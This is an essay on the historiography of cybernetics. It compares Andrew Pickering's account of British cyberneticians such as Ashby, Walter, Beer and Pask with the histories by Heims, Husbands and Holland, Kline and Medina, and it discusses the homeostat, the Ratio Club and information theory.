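# Andrew Pickering's history of cybernetics compared with those of Heims, Husbands and Holland, Kline and Medina

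## Five histories of cybernetics and what Pickering set out to do

Cybernetics is the science of control and communication in animals and machines. The American mathematician Norbert Wiener and some friends coined the word in 1947, from the Greek for steersman, and Wiener (1948) used the definition as the subtitle of *Cybernetics*. The central idea is feedback. A thermostat senses the temperature of a room, switches the heating on or off, and senses the result, which keeps the room near a chosen temperature. It is a servomechanism, the engineers' term for a device that uses feedback to cancel departures from a set value. Wiener came to the subject by working on servomechanisms during the Second World War, but his 1948 book also connected feedback to digital computers (then new), early work on neural networks, psychiatry, the social sciences, and information theory, Claude Shannon's mathematical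 theory that measures information by how much uncertainty a message removes.

People took very different things from this bundle. In the Soviet Union, according to the archive of the Cybernetics Society, "cybernetics" covered large parts of control theory, computing and the modelling of brains, while Americans for some years used the word only for feedback devices, which they treated as engineering. Andrew Pickering (2010), a sociologist and historian of science, remarks in *The Cybernetic Brain* that everyone can more or less have their own history of cybernetics. His is about a few British builders of adaptive machines. Four other histories cover related subjects.

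Steve Heims's *The Cybernetics Group* (1991) is about the Macy conferences, ten American meetings held from 1946 to 1953 at which mathematicians, engineers, brain scientists and social scientists discussed cybernetics. Phil Husbands and Owen Holland's *The Ratio Club* (2008) is about a London dining club of 21 mostly young scientists who met to discuss cybernetics from 1949 to 1955 and held a reunion in 1958. Ronald Kline's *The Cybernetics Moment* (2015) follows cybernetics and information theory in the United States. Its aim, according to the review *Information, cybernetics and the second industrial revolution*, which quotes Kline, is to explain "why we came to believe that we live in an information age". Eden Medina's *Cybernetic Revolutionaries* (2011) is about Project Cybersyn, in which Salvador Allende's government in Chile tried between 1971 and 1973 to use cybernetic models and a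 telex network to help manage nationalised industry. In his review of Pickering, *Is the Network a Brain?*, Jonathan Goodwin refers readers to Medina for the detailed cultural history of that project.

| History | People studied | Country | Main question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heims, 1991 | The Macy group, especially Warren McCulloch and Gregory Bateson | United States | What did the group do for postwar social science? |
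| Husbands and Holland, 2008 | The 21 members of the Ratio Club | Britain | Who were they, and what did the meetings do for their science? |
| Pickering, 2010 | Grey Walter, Ross Ashby, Stafford Beer, Gordon Pask; also Bateson and R. D. Laing | Britain | What did cybernetics look like in practice, and what view of the world went with it? |
| Medina, 2011 | Beer and the makers of Project Cybersyn | Chile | How did technology and politics meet in the project? |
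| Kline, 2015 | Wiener, Shannon and the Americans who took up their ideas | United States | Why do we call our age the information age? |

The histories cover some of the same people. Walter and Ashby belonged to the Ratio Club, Bateson went to the Macy conferences, and Beer advised Project Cybersyn. The histories' disagreements are often about these people. They also use different evidence. Husbands and Holland worked from archives, members' papers and interviews with surviving members. Pickering got a good deal of information directly from Beer before his death in 2002, and had help afterwards from Beer's partner and daughter.

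### Pickering's choice of people and machines

In the first chapter, Pickering calls his book "very much my own history of cybernetics in Britain" and says that the people in it are the ones whose work "interests me most". He does not claim to cover the field. Historians of cybernetics are not always this open about their own interests. A writer on the site of the American Society for Cybernetics complains that most of them let their own purposes obscure the facts, but excuses Heims because he at least admits to having such purposes.

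Pickering's history focuses on four people. Walter (1910–77) was a brain researcher who also built small mobile robots called "tortoises". Ashby (1903–72) worked in psychiatric research. Beer (1926–2002) spent two decades in the steel and publishing industries and in consulting, and founded what he called management cybernetics. Pask (1928–96) built odd interactive machines, such as Musicolour, which turned a musical performance into a light show and stopped responding when the playing became repetitive.

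Pickering's sociological reason for grouping these four is that they had a lot to do with one another. Walter and Ashby never did research together but read and commented on each other's work (relations soured in 1959, when Ashby briefly became Walter's boss). Beer and Pask arrived in the 1950s and were friends for life. The reason is fair but not very selective, since the Ratio Club alone had nineteen other members. The choice was mostly a matter of taste, as Pickering more or less says.

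The detour through Bateson, an anthropologist, and Laing, a radical psychiatrist, is more revealing. Walter's and Ashby's models of the sick brain were close to the shock therapies and lobotomies of their day, and Pickering wants to show that cybernetic psychiatry could be something else. Bateson turned from the brain as an organ to the self and how other people can trap it in contradictory demands, which he called double binds. Laing put into practice the idea that psychiatrist and patient are both adaptive systems. Pickering writes that, in an important sense, these two were "more cybernetic than Walter and Ashby". Since Walter and Ashby were founders of the field, this would be a strange claim unless he already had a standard for what cybernetics was at its best. He does, and it explains much of his choice of whom to include in the book and how much room to give them.

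Pickering also chose to write about machines and projects, or "what cybernetics looked like when people did it, rather than just thought it". Most histories of cybernetics, he says, are histories of ideas. His opening page mentions Ashby's machine on the front page of the *Daily Herald* in December 1948, Walter's tortoises on BBC television, Beer's plan for a factory controlled by a colony of insects or a pond, and then Chile, but it doesn't discuss feedback. This approach gives little weight to ideas that nobody built, and it can give great weight to a machine even where its builder drew a different lesson from it than Pickering does.

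In *Sketches of Another Future*, a talk given just after the book came out, Pickering (2010) describes having "gone native" among the cyberneticians and wanting to contribute to their science as well as report it. *The Mangle of Practice* (1995), which was largely about physics, had already described scientific work as a "dance of agency", in which people act on materials, the materials do something unexpected, and people adjust. By Pickering's account, physicists did not see the world that way, but the cyberneticians seemed to, and they had built machines that acted it out. Readers may wonder how much of this view Pickering found in British cybernetics and how much came from the earlier book.

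### A brain that acts, in a world nobody can master

Pickering makes two central claims, the first of which is about the brain. Most of us, and certainly academics, naturally think of the brain as a store of knowledge, such as memories, stories and pictures of the world. Pickering calls this the representational brain, and argues that early artificial intelligence, which manipulated symbols that stood for things, built the same view into computer programs. The British cyberneticians thought of the brain as performative. In their view it acts, and its special job is adaptation, which means getting a body through situations it has never met before. Pickering's best evidence is Ashby's 1948 remark that to a biologist "the brain is not a thinking machine, it is an acting machine". Pickering grants that knowledge can help an animal adapt, so the two views differ over whether knowledge or action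 comes first.

Goodwin notes that behaviourist psychology, which also studied what animals do rather than how they picture the world, strongly influenced early cybernetics. Goodwin finds it peculiar that an offshoot of behaviourism should inspire a counterculture devoted to freedom. The point has some force against Pickering's preference for the performative brain as the more liberating one. Ashby's own examples of adaptation included a clearly performative brain, that of a rat on an electrified floor, which thrashed about until it happened to hit the pedal that stopped the shocks.

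The other claim is about what the world is like, and Pickering calls it an ontology. On this telling, physicists assume that the world has a definite structure that they can find and write down. In 1959, Beer defined cybernetics as the science of "exceedingly complex systems", such as the brain, the firm and the economy. Some of these systems are too complicated for anyone to understand fully. Others keep changing, so what we learn about them goes out of date. The general view behind this is that the world can always surprise us and we never fully master it. Pickering calls this view the ontology of unknowability.

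Pickering says that a science of the unknowable sounds like a contradiction, but its aim is to get along with unknowable systems, which does not require a complete description of them. In an earlier paper on Beer, *The Science of the Unknowable*, Pickering (2006) adds that this makes time matter, because people have to deal with a real surprise when it happens, and more data about the past will not have prepared them for it. Beer compared most businesses to a driver going flat out down the motorway with eyes on the rear-view mirror. If the world will keep surprising us, a brain that can adapt is more useful than one that stores pictures of the world.

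None of the cyberneticians stated this view explicitly or even used the word "ontology", though Beer came close. In *Pickering's Cybernetics*, a talk looking back on the book, Pickering (2025) calls the search for a common essence in their writings "a mistake" and says, "I made up my own story of what they had in common." He still defends the story because he thinks it goes deeper than the texts and ties the projects together. That isn't absurd, since historians often find patterns that the people involved had no name for. But quotations can't settle the matter, so the case has to rest mostly on the machines, above all Ashby's homeostat.

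### How the homeostat works

Ashby built the homeostat in 1948 as a model of the adaptive brain. It has four linked units, each with a pivoted magnet that can swing to either side of a central position. The variables of interest are the four magnets' angles from that position, x₁, x₂, x₃ and x₄. A wire on each magnet dips into a trough of water with a voltage across it, so the wire picks up a different voltage at each angle. A valve circuit turns that voltage into an output current roughly proportional to the angle.

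The current goes to the other three units, where it runs through coils that push on their magnets. (A unit can feed its own magnet as well.) On the way in, one control sets the direction of the push and another sets how much of the current gets through. So the push on magnet 1 is roughly proportional to

a₁₁x₁ + a₁₂x₂ + a₁₃x₃ + a₁₄x₄

where each *a* is a positive or negative number that the controls determine, and the other three magnets have sums of the same form. Every magnet moves every other, and the movements change the currents, which change the movements. This is the homeostat's first feedback. With some values of the *a*'s, a magnet that someone nudges aside comes back to the centre and the whole set settles down. With others, each push makes the next one bigger and the magnets swing out faster and faster.

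If a person had to find the good values by hand, this would be an elaborate servomechanism. Ashby added a second feedback that changes the values themselves. Each unit has a stepping switch with 25 positions. Each position puts different values into the circuit, and Ashby took these values from a published table of random numbers. Four switches give 25⁴, or 390,625, combinations. As long as a magnet stays near the centre, its switch doesn't move. When the magnet swings out to about 45 degrees, its current becomes strong enough to close a relay, and the switch moves one position. If the magnet is still that far out a moment later, the switch moves again. Once some combination brings the magnet back, the relay opens and the switch stays where it is. The circuit doesn't pick good settings in advance or learn from bad ones, but keeps replacing bad settings until it reaches one that holds the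 magnet near the centre.

Ashby called a system with this double arrangement ultrastable. In his general definition, which Principia Cybernetica Web's *Ultrastable System* reproduces, the second feedback works "intermittently and at a much slower order of speed" than the first. It is slower because each new setting needs a little time to prove stable or unstable before the switch moves on.

A simple demonstration used one unit wired back into itself. Ashby pushed the magnet aside and it returned. Then he reversed a connection, so that the circuit drove the magnet further out until the switch moved. The first new setting happened to work. He reversed the connection again, and this time three settings failed before the fourth held. In another test, with three units running, Ashby tied two of the magnets together with a light glass fibre, which he had thought of doing only after finishing the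 machine. The system became unstable, and the switches moved until they found settings that were stable with the fibre in place. When Ashby removed the fibre, the system became unstable again.

Ashby compared the homeostat with an automatic pilot. An ordinary automatic pilot connected to the ailerons the wrong way round will make every roll worse until the plane is lost. A homeostat connected the same way would also make the roll worse at first, but once the roll was large enough to trigger its switches, it would keep changing its connections until it found one that brought the plane level.

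### Why the homeostat matters so much to Pickering

The homeostat's hardware illustrates both of Pickering's claims. The machine adapts, although nothing inside any one unit represents its surroundings, which are the other three units, or predicts what they will do. Each unit puts out a current, takes in what comes back, and changes its own wiring if the result is bad, so the machine is a performative brain in its simplest form. In a 2022 interview, The Santiago Boys' *Andy Pickering*, Pickering contrasts the homeostat with the servomechanism that was central for Wiener. He says the thermostat eliminates variations, while the homeostat experiments with whatever world it is in.

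Pickering calls this "ontological theatre", meaning that a device acts out a view of what the world is like. An orrery, a clockwork model of the planets, represents the world of Newton's astronomy, in which everything follows a fixed and knowable plan. A set of homeostats represents a world in which things keep affecting one another and none fully knows the rest. Pickering sees Beer's factories and Pask's artworks as further examples of this second view.

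Pickering's reading of the homeostat is a good one, but the machine also supports a duller one. Ashby insisted that the homeostat as a whole is determinate, since the magnets and switch positions together fix what happens next, and even the random values came from a printed table. Its changes look spontaneous only to someone who watches the magnets and ignores the switches. The machine is therefore unknowable only from the position of a unit inside it, and Ashby, who built it, could know all of it. Pickering can answer that we are in the unit's position too, since we are inside the world and have no full description of how it works. That seems right, but it is an argument about us, and the homeostat only illustrates it.

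The homeostat's goal is a harder problem, because however freely the machine changes its wiring, it does so to get its magnets back to the middle. Pickering's 2006 paper calls it "a device for staying the same" and reports that Walter gave it the species name *Machina sopora*, a mocking reference to sleep. This fits badly with the open-ended novelty that Pickering prizes in British cybernetics. The review *Cybernetics in Action* makes the related complaint that the book is vague about what kind of ontology it has in mind and has relatively little on how performance could change the nature of things. The homeostat doesn't help much there, since it only finds new ways to reach the same goal.

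An operator can lock the settings of any unit in Ashby's machine. If every unit is free to change, they all adapt to one another, and Pickering calls the set-up symmetric. If one is locked, the others have to adapt to it, and the set-up is asymmetric. The difference matters politically because Ashby used both set-ups as models of human affairs. He thought social planning should be a mutual adjustment between the planners and the people they plan for. His model of psychiatric treatment was asymmetric. The doctor stood firm while the patient went through one reconfiguration after another until the result looked something like normality.

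## Nation and war: the Macy conferences, the Ratio Club and Pickering's Britain

In the standard account, cybernetics began with an anti-aircraft predictor that Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build during the Second World War. A shell takes time to arrive, so a gunner has to aim where the plane will be, and the predictor was meant to estimate that position by extrapolating from the plane's path so far. The project failed, but it led Wiener to think of purpose itself as feedback, which in this case worked to reduce the distance between the plane and the exploding shells. In 1943 Wiener, Bigelow and the Mexican physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth published a paper that applied this analysis to machines, animals and people.

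Pickering tells the story in much this way in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, a later essay on that paper. In *The Cybernetic Brain*, he calls it a good description of Wiener's own path but thinks it fits the British badly. As evidence, he uses a photograph from the early 1950s of Wiener, McCulloch, Ashby and Walter, captioned as the four pioneers of cybernetics. Pickering points out that all of them except Wiener spent much or all of their careers in research on the human brain, often in psychiatric settings. So he writes of the "specifically psychiatric origins of cybernetics".

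But McCulloch was American, and Pickering calls him the guiding spirit of cybernetics in the United States. So although the photograph is decent evidence that psychiatry mattered, it is poor evidence that this was something British. Pickering tends to merge the contrast between psychiatry and war with the contrast between Britain and America. The histories by Heims and by Husbands and Holland make it easier to separate the two.

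### Heims on the Macy group

The group Heims wrote about included McCulloch, the mathematicians Wiener and John von Neumann, the young logician Walter Pitts, the anthropologists Margaret Mead and Gregory Bateson, the psychologists Kurt Lewin and Molly Harrower, the psychoanalyst Lawrence Kubie and the philosopher F. S. C. Northrop. As Heims tells it, they wanted to see whether ideas from the war years (cybernetics, information theory and the theory of computers) could serve as a basis for alliances between their fields. They argued about vision, language, the brain as a digital machine, insanity and how to make wise decisions.

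Much of what historians know about the Macy conferences comes from Heims. According to the American Society for Cybernetics' *The Macy Conferences*, nobody published proceedings for the first five, which were by all accounts the liveliest, and Heims did his research decades later, talking with many of the people involved. The record of half the series therefore depends heavily on his work and on what people remembered long afterwards.

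The social scientists are the main reason the Macy conferences became more than a seminar on feedback. Mead and Bateson were unlikely guests at a meeting of hard scientists, but the American Society for Cybernetics credits them with spreading the new ideas well beyond engineering and natural science. Husbands and Holland, who rely on Heims for the American side, also describe a group that began with mathematicians, engineers and brain scientists. In their account, it grew into a much wider enterprise when Mead, Bateson, the social scientist Lawrence Frank and others found new uses for its wartime ideas. Heims also ties the group's thinking to the mood of early Cold War America, which mixed confidence with fear.

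The Macy group included a psychoanalyst and two anthropologists, and it spent some of its time on insanity. Its interests were therefore close to those that Pickering values in the British cyberneticians, and American cybernetics looks less tied to gunnery than his contrast would suggest.

### The Ratio Club

John Bates, a neurologist at the National Hospital for Nervous Diseases in London, thought of the Ratio Club in July 1949, around the time of a Cambridge symposium on animal behaviour. On 27 July he wrote to Walter that he knew about fifteen people "who had Wiener's ideas before Wiener's book appeared". He proposed a dining club where they could eat a simple meal, turn their chairs towards a blackboard and argue. The club officially admitted only people who had had Wiener's ideas before the book, but Bates didn't apply this rule very strictly. He invited the engineer John Westcott, who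 had just spent a year in Wiener's laboratory, on the looser ground that Westcott had been thinking about cybernetics before the book came out.

The condition sounds like bragging, and there was some national pride in it. Wiener had written in *Cybernetics* that the British were as interested and well informed as the Americans but had made less progress in unifying the subject. In a 1952 draft for the *British Medical Journal*, Bates wrote more calmly that Wiener had been the first to collect the ideas in one book, but that biologists who had worked with engineers during the war already knew them. Husbands and Holland think this is broadly right, though some of the mathematicians had learned Wiener's methods from his own wartime reports and drafts.

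Bates's other rule was that no professors could join, and any member who became one was supposed to resign. British science was hierarchical, and Bates thought senior people would inhibit discussion. Ashby was already in his mid-forties and director of research at a mental hospital. He wondered in his journal how he had got in, and put it down to his "chronically juvenile appearance".

At the first meeting, in September 1949, Bates told the members that their selection was somewhat arbitrary because he had drawn them from a network of his friends, and that the club had no sociologists and no northerners. Alan Turing, who worked in Manchester, joined soon afterwards. Bates used a table of random numbers to set the order of the members' introductory talks, as Ashby had done to choose the homeostat's settings. Husbands and Holland list 38 known meetings, on subjects including pattern recognition,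 noise in the nervous system, the education of a digital computer and, one evening in 1951, telepathy.

The club published no proceedings, and *The origins of British cybernetics*, a 2011 paper by Holland and Husbands, describes it as so poorly documented that its importance is hard to judge from published sources. The paper therefore relies mainly on letters and notebooks from archives in Britain and the United States. It also uses interviews, but the surviving members' memories conflict. Half recalled that everyone pronounced the club's name "rat-ee-oh", as in Latin, and half that everyone pronounced it like the ratio of two numbers.

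### Radar, gunnery and the mental hospital

Husbands and Holland agree with Pickering that the club was interested mainly in the brain sciences, and Bates hoped that cybernetics would help to explain the nervous system. Husbands and Holland differ from Pickering on where the ideas came from, and write that many began in secret wartime research on radar, gunnery control and the first digital computers.

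Britain did little biological research for the war effort. Instead, it gave most of its biologists some training in electronics and put them to work on radar and communications. Radar theory is largely about getting as much information as possible from a signal. Biologists who worked with it came to see a radar set as a kind of artificial sense organ, and then asked whether the same theory might explain natural senses such as vision. Engineers learned from the biologists too, and those working on automatic gun aiming began to see how much intelligent behaviour depends on coordinating sensing with acting. One of them, the physicist Donald MacKay, struggled to design artificial sense organs for naval gun-directors. After the war he heard a lot of talk about the brain as a computer, doubted that it was any ordinary kind of computer, and went into brain research to find out what it was.

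At least nine of the club's 21 members had done radar research. Bates and the psychologist William Hick had worked on how people track targets by eye in gunnery. Turing and the statistician Jack Good had broken codes at Bletchley Park. In all, at least thirteen members had worked during the war on the technologies that fed into cybernetics. Most of the others were medically trained and spent the war as doctors or in medical research.

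Walter is one of the nine on the radar list. He said that the original inspiration for the tortoises came from wartime conversations with Kenneth Craik, a Cambridge psychologist who was then studying how people operate and service artillery machinery. The tortoises are among Pickering's best examples of a playful science of the brain, so their link to a gunnery researcher complicates the view that this science came out of psychiatry. But Walter had been a brain researcher before the war and went back to it afterwards, so the war did not give him his subject.

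Ashby fits Pickering's account much better. Husbands and Holland credit him with being the first to propose, in 1940, that the nervous system is a self-correcting device that works mainly by negative feedback. Wiener, Bigelow and Rosenblueth reached the same idea independently three years later. When Ashby, a psychiatrist, wrote to Craik in 1944, he had been working for some years on whether a randomly connected brain could organise itself through experience. This is already close to the idea behind the homeostat, and it doesn't obviously come from work on radar. Ashby did build the homeostat from four Royal Air Force bomb control units, but these were a source of relays and switches for a hospital researcher in the 1940s, and his use of them is little evidence of why he wanted to build the machine.

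Of Pickering's other two main figures, Pask was still a teenager when the war ended. Beer came to cybernetics from operational research, which uses mathematics to help run organisations. Its British founders developed it during the war to fit radar and other new technologies into military tactics. Beer later became interested in what operational research could not do.

Some of the best evidence for Pickering's account comes from Husbands and Holland themselves. McCulloch gave the talk at the club's first meeting, and their *Warren McCulloch and the British Cyberneticians* (Husbands and Holland, 2012) explains why he was in London. He had come for an Anglo-American symposium on psychosurgery and physical treatments in psychiatry, where the other American speakers included Walter Freeman, the leading enthusiast for lobotomy. McCulloch's host was Turner McLardy, a psychiatrist at the Maudsley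 Hospital and a founding member of the club. Bates timed the first meeting so that McCulloch could be there, which means that a club with many radar men in it began alongside a psychiatric conference.

So psychiatry was one of several sources from the start. It explains Ashby well, Walter in part, and most of the Ratio Club hardly at all. The review *Cybernetics in Action* sides with Pickering and finds good evidence in the book that the cybernetic study of adaptation had less to do with the military than with places such as Laing's asylums. But Laing's experiments date from the second half of the 1960s, so they are evidence of what people did with cybernetics twenty years on, not of where it came from.

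Pickering might not mind this much. He told Davenport (2021), in *Discovering the Cybernetic Brain*, that the military connection is "a sort of original sin for many people", and he plainly doesn't think the sin is unforgivable. In his 2025 talk, he follows the theorist Donna Haraway, who holds that the cyborg came out of the military-industrial complex but may still lead to something better. His earlier chapter on Bateson and Laing makes the same kind of argument about psychiatry and electroshock.

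This is a good answer, since people can do new things with an idea wherever it came from. But it applies equally to both origins. If the anti-aircraft predictor doesn't count against later cybernetics, the mental hospital doesn't count in its favour, and it is less clear why Pickering needs the psychiatric origin. The mental hospital of the 1940s was hardly a benign origin either. Pickering notes that Ashby's asymmetric model of therapy was also Ashby's picture of war.

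### Grim Americans and playful Britons

In his 2022 interview with The Santiago Boys, Pickering described the national difference mostly as one of mood. American cybernetics was "grim", while the British were having fun. He cited McCulloch's recollection that the arguments at the Macy conferences were so vicious that by the end of each day people couldn't talk to one another. He attributed the grimness to the war and to a certain approach to automation. The year before, he had given Davenport another reason, the American urge to be "scientific", with a lot of mathematics and logic. He saw the British as amateurs whom no institution held to account, so they could go off in all sorts of directions.

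People at the time noticed something similar. In 1947, after meeting Wiener and McCulloch in America, Walter wrote that the Americans were thinking along the same lines as Craik "but with much less sparkle and humour". Bates, disappointed by McCulloch's opening talk, complained to Walter that he found all Americans less clever than they seemed to think they were. These letters support Pickering up to a point, but Walter and Bates also sound as if they thought others were getting the credit.

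The Macy conferences don't sound uniformly grim, however. The early ones were lively enough to make Mead and Bateson enthusiastic, and the vicious disagreements may at least show that people were interested. The British also wanted to be scientific. When Bates was recruiting for the Ratio Club, the zoologist John Pringle asked for a mathematician to keep everyone in check and stop the discussion from getting vague. This was partly why the club invited Turing.

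The word "amateur" also needs care. In *Cybernetics and the dual-edged sword of disciplinarity*, Carrigan (2019) calls Pickering's subjects the fun wing of the field and quotes him as writing that cybernetics "emerged from nowhere" as far as established fields and careers were concerned. Husbands and Holland insist that the Ratio Club was "no amateur cybernetics appreciation society". Both can be right, because Pickering means that nobody employed these people to do cybernetics, while Husbands and Holland mean that they were very good at it and had been doing it for years. But "from nowhere" is hard to accept as an account of the ideas, because several members had learned them during the war in government laboratories, where they worked on urgent problems and had large responsibilities. Pringle was barely thirty when he took charge of all of Britain's airborne radar development.

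The people also moved about too much to be divided neatly by nation. Of Pickering's six figures, only Walter and Ashby belonged to the Ratio Club. Ashby presented the homeostat at the ninth Macy conference in 1952, according to the British Library (2016), and later became a professor at the University of Illinois, where Pickering would spend most of his career. Beer had strong personal ties to Wiener and McCulloch. McCulloch went to the club whenever he could get to Britain, and Pitts and Shannon also attended meetings. Husbands and Holland suggest that the club was closer to McCulloch's interests than the sprawling Macy group was. At the London symposium on psychosurgery, McCulloch argued that machines could have ideas and purposes, while Frederick Golla, the director of Walter's institute in Bristol, doubted that a mechanical account of neurosis was possible.

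Bateson, an Englishman who had settled abroad, is the hardest case. In his 2010 talk Pickering called Bateson "one of the founders of cybernetics in the US", but in 2021 he told Davenport that the branch he cared about was cybernetics "as it developed in Britain", and included Bateson in it. Pickering could reasonably claim him for either country, but Bateson is harder to use as evidence that the two countries had different kinds of cybernetics, because much of the British branch's best psychiatry would then come from a man who learned his cybernetics in America.

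The two groups did differ in scope. The Ratio Club stayed close to the brain and had no sociologists, while the Macy conferences included anthropologists and psychologists and spread into the social sciences. Pickering's British cybernetics begins with the brain but goes on to management, psychiatry as a relation between people, art and architecture. In breadth it looks more like Heims's Macy group than the Ratio Club, even though two of its founders belonged to the London club.

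The club may not be a fair sample of Britain. In an Oxford doctoral thesis, *A serendipity of mavericks*, Williams (2024) argues that the little historical writing on British cybernetics has concentrated on the Ratio Club, which was the most visible part of the movement but not the most significant. Williams places the club in a wider history that runs to a 1958 symposium at the National Physical Laboratory on the mechanisation of thought, and takes in early computing, the philosophy of mind and artificial intelligence. This weakens any comparison of nations based on the Ratio Club and the Macy conferences. It weakens Pickering's contrast at least as much, since that rests on fewer people, whom he chose because he liked their work. He admits that taste also shaped the American side of his contrast, recalling in the 2025 talk that he got "no joy, literally" from reading Wiener and found McCulloch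 "pretty baffling".

### What the historians take from one another

The historians mostly use one another's work to cover the country they haven't studied. The 2008 chapter on the Ratio Club, which came out before Pickering's book, cites Heims on the spread of American cybernetics into the social sciences. By 2012 Husbands and Holland could cite Pickering as well. Their paper on McCulloch opens with the photograph of the four pioneers that Pickering had used, but they use it to illustrate the growing acceptance that there were important British contributions from the outset. They list Pickering's book among the works that support this. They also cite it for the view that similar ideas developed in Britain in parallel with America and, at first, largely independently, though neither point requires cybernetics to have come from psychiatry.

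Pickering's later essay on the 1943 paper lists Kline's history and Claus Pias's edition of the Macy transcripts, but neither Heims nor Husbands and Holland. Its account of Wiener's war work relies on the historian Peter Galison, whom Pickering also cited in *The Cybernetic Brain* for the story of cybernetics' military origins.

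## Information: Kline's history against Pickering's

Kline's history of cybernetics is largely a history of the word "information." Wiener and Shannon gave the word a mathematical meaning in the 1940s, and by the 1980s people were using it to name the age they lived in. Kline asks how that happened, and why cybernetics lost standing in the same period even though it had done much to make the word popular.

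Shannon's measure depends on how uncertain the receiver is before a message arrives. The toss of a fair coin gives one bit. A choice among eight equally likely messages gives three, because three yes-or-no answers are enough to pick one thing out of eight. In general, a choice among N equally likely messages gives log₂ N bits, and if some messages are likelier than others the average is

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

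where the *p*'s are the messages' probabilities. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten gives only about 0.47 bits a toss, and a two-headed coin gives none. What the messages mean makes no difference. Thomas Swann's review of Kline, *Information, cybernetics and the second industrial revolution*, defends this as a sensible definition for an electrical engineer, who has to work out how much capacity a channel needs. Shannon knew that the word had other senses. He even thought that his quantity should have a different name, but he couldn't find a good one.

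Wiener arrived at much the same measure independently but used it differently. David Auerbach's review of Kline, *A Coming of (Information) Age Story* (*Issues in Science and Technology*), cites Kline's summary that Shannon wanted to encode signals so that they would get through noise efficiently, while Wiener wanted to filter signals out of noise and predict what they would do next. Wiener also made much bigger claims, holding that information was neither matter nor energy, and that a second industrial revolution would depend on transmitting information as the first had depended on transmitting energy. Kline thinks these claims supplied the rhetoric for the later "information age".

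### How the word outlived the science

Most people came to use "information" more loosely, to mean the stuff that computers store and process. Kline describes this as a change from the mathematical sense, but Swann notices that some of Kline's own evidence suggests otherwise. The computer scientist Edmund Berkeley was already talking about "storing information" in the late 1940s. So the everyday meaning probably didn't grow out of Shannon's. It was already in use, and the new theories and machines gave it prestige.

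Cybernetics was fashionable in the early 1950s, and its reputation suffered as a result. Science-fiction writers liked it, and so did L. Ron Hubbard, the founder of Scientology. Wiener had to get a lawyer to demand that Hubbard's Dianetics Foundation take him off its list of associate members. Scientists came to regard the field as a fad. Kline cites Walter, one of Pickering's heroes, who complained that cybernetic theorems had rarely "predicted a novel effect or explained a mysterious one". Benjamin Peters notes another setback in his review, which has the same title as Kline's book, *The Cybernetics Moment, or Why We Call Our Age the Information Age*. By John McCarthy's account, the organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth conference invented the term "artificial intelligence" to distinguish their work from cybernetics.

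The CIA worried that the Soviet Union was ahead in cybernetics and helped to set up the American Society for Cybernetics in 1964, but the revival was only partial. The founders died, and younger scientists were less interested. By 1982, when Margaret Thatcher proclaimed an Information Technology Year, cybernetics had been reduced in popular speech to what Kline calls "the all-purpose adjective of cyber" (quoted by Moritz Ingwersen in BSLS's *Kline, Ronald R, The Cybernetics Moment*). Information theory survived better, which Auerbach attributes to its equations, since engineers could keep using them whatever they thought of Wiener's philosophy.

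Kline regrets the outcome because he thinks today's talk of information is poorer than the discussions it replaced. Peters isn't convinced, since Kline documents the richness of the earlier discussions in detail but gives little evidence that today's are poorer.

Pickering describes the decline differently. In his 2025 talk he says cyberneticians threw away what had made the field attractive, mainly its machines. Since the 1970s, in his view, they have concentrated on management, governance, conversation and ethics. This may be true of the cybernetics societies he knows, but it can't explain the American decline that Kline describes, which began in the late 1950s, when people were still building the machines. Pickering's answer to Davenport in 2021 was closer to Kline's account. He said that regular meetings had held Wiener's mixture of subjects together for a while before it split into separate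 disciplines.

### Where Pickering puts information

Pickering's cybernetics is about people and things that act on one another. In the 2025 talk he says they are coupled "at the level of performance (rather than simply information)". The word "simply" leaves information some role, but he gives it little attention, and he usually contrasts computers with cybernetics. In the first chapter of *The Cybernetic Brain*, he lists them with bridges, lathes and televisions as machines that engineers design to be indifferent to their surroundings. In his 2006 paper on Beer, he links bigger databases and faster information systems to the belief that people can know the world more or less completely and so control it.

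Pickering goes further in "Cybernetics in Britain", his chapter in Hui's collection *Cybernetics for the 21st Century* (2024), where he contrasts Beer's hope of using a living system such as a pond as a computer with conventional computing, in which engineers control exactly what silicon chips do. For Pickering, then, the technology that gave Kline's "information age" its name belongs to the view of the world that cybernetics opposed.

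The Americans had information, but like the British they also had machines that did things, and one is on the cover of Kline's own book. Karl Stephan, in another review under the book's title, describes the photograph, which shows Wiener in 1949 with a large cigar, looking at a tangle of wires and vacuum tubes on what could be tricycle wheels. The machine moved in response to changing light, as Walter's tortoises did.

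### Information at the Ratio Club

The British evidence is a bigger problem for Pickering. Husbands and Holland list information theory first among the club's dominant themes. Shannon's papers were hard to find in Britain in the late 1940s, and the young physiologist Horace Barlow first saw them when Bates sent him copies with an invitation to join the club. The mathematician Philip Woodward, who worked on radar, gave the biologists lessons in the subject. When the field's main journal, now the *IEEE Transactions on Information Theory*, published its first issue in 1953, club members had written 14 of the 22 full papers and Shannon had written three. That proportion somewhat overstates the club's prominence, because the issue printed the proceedings of a 1950 symposium in London, but the members clearly cared about information.

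They also used information theory to study action. The psychologist William Hick used it to measure a performance, and found that the time people take to make a choice is proportional to the logarithm of the number of alternatives. Each doubling of the alternatives, from two to four or from four to eight, therefore adds one bit and the same amount of time. Barlow suggested in his 1953 paper on the frog's retina that some of its cells work as fly detectors, so that the eye passes on what is useful to the frog and drops much of the rest. He later proposed that the nervous system recodes its signals to remove redundancy, the part of a message that the receiver could have predicted. When newer data made this hard to sustain, he argued that the brain exploits redundancy instead.

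Not everyone in the club accepted Shannon's measure. MacKay said in his introductory talk that no single number could define information adequately, and he worked out a version that took account of context and meaning. Though he objected to Shannon's theory, he wanted to keep the idea of information.

Pickering could reply that Ashby is one of his subjects and that Hick, Barlow, Woodward and MacKay are not. Several members of the club remembered Ashby as too absorbed in his own theories to learn from anyone. But according to Husbands and Holland, his journals show him becoming convinced that information theory mattered. In 1950 he sent the club a list of 28 questions to discuss. Four mention information theory, which he wanted to apply to the sense organs, optical illusions, insect colonies and heredity.

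That year he also argued with the physicist Thomas Gold about how much information an animal's genes must contain. Gold pointed out that a single bit can set off the most complicated organisation once the machinery to produce it exists. Ashby returned to the problem in a 1952 paper on whether a mechanical chess player could beat its designer. He argued that random processes, such as mutations in evolution, could supply information that the designer had not put in. Hick disagreed in print. The debate was about novelty, which Pickering most values in British cybernetics, and Ashby conducted it in terms of information.

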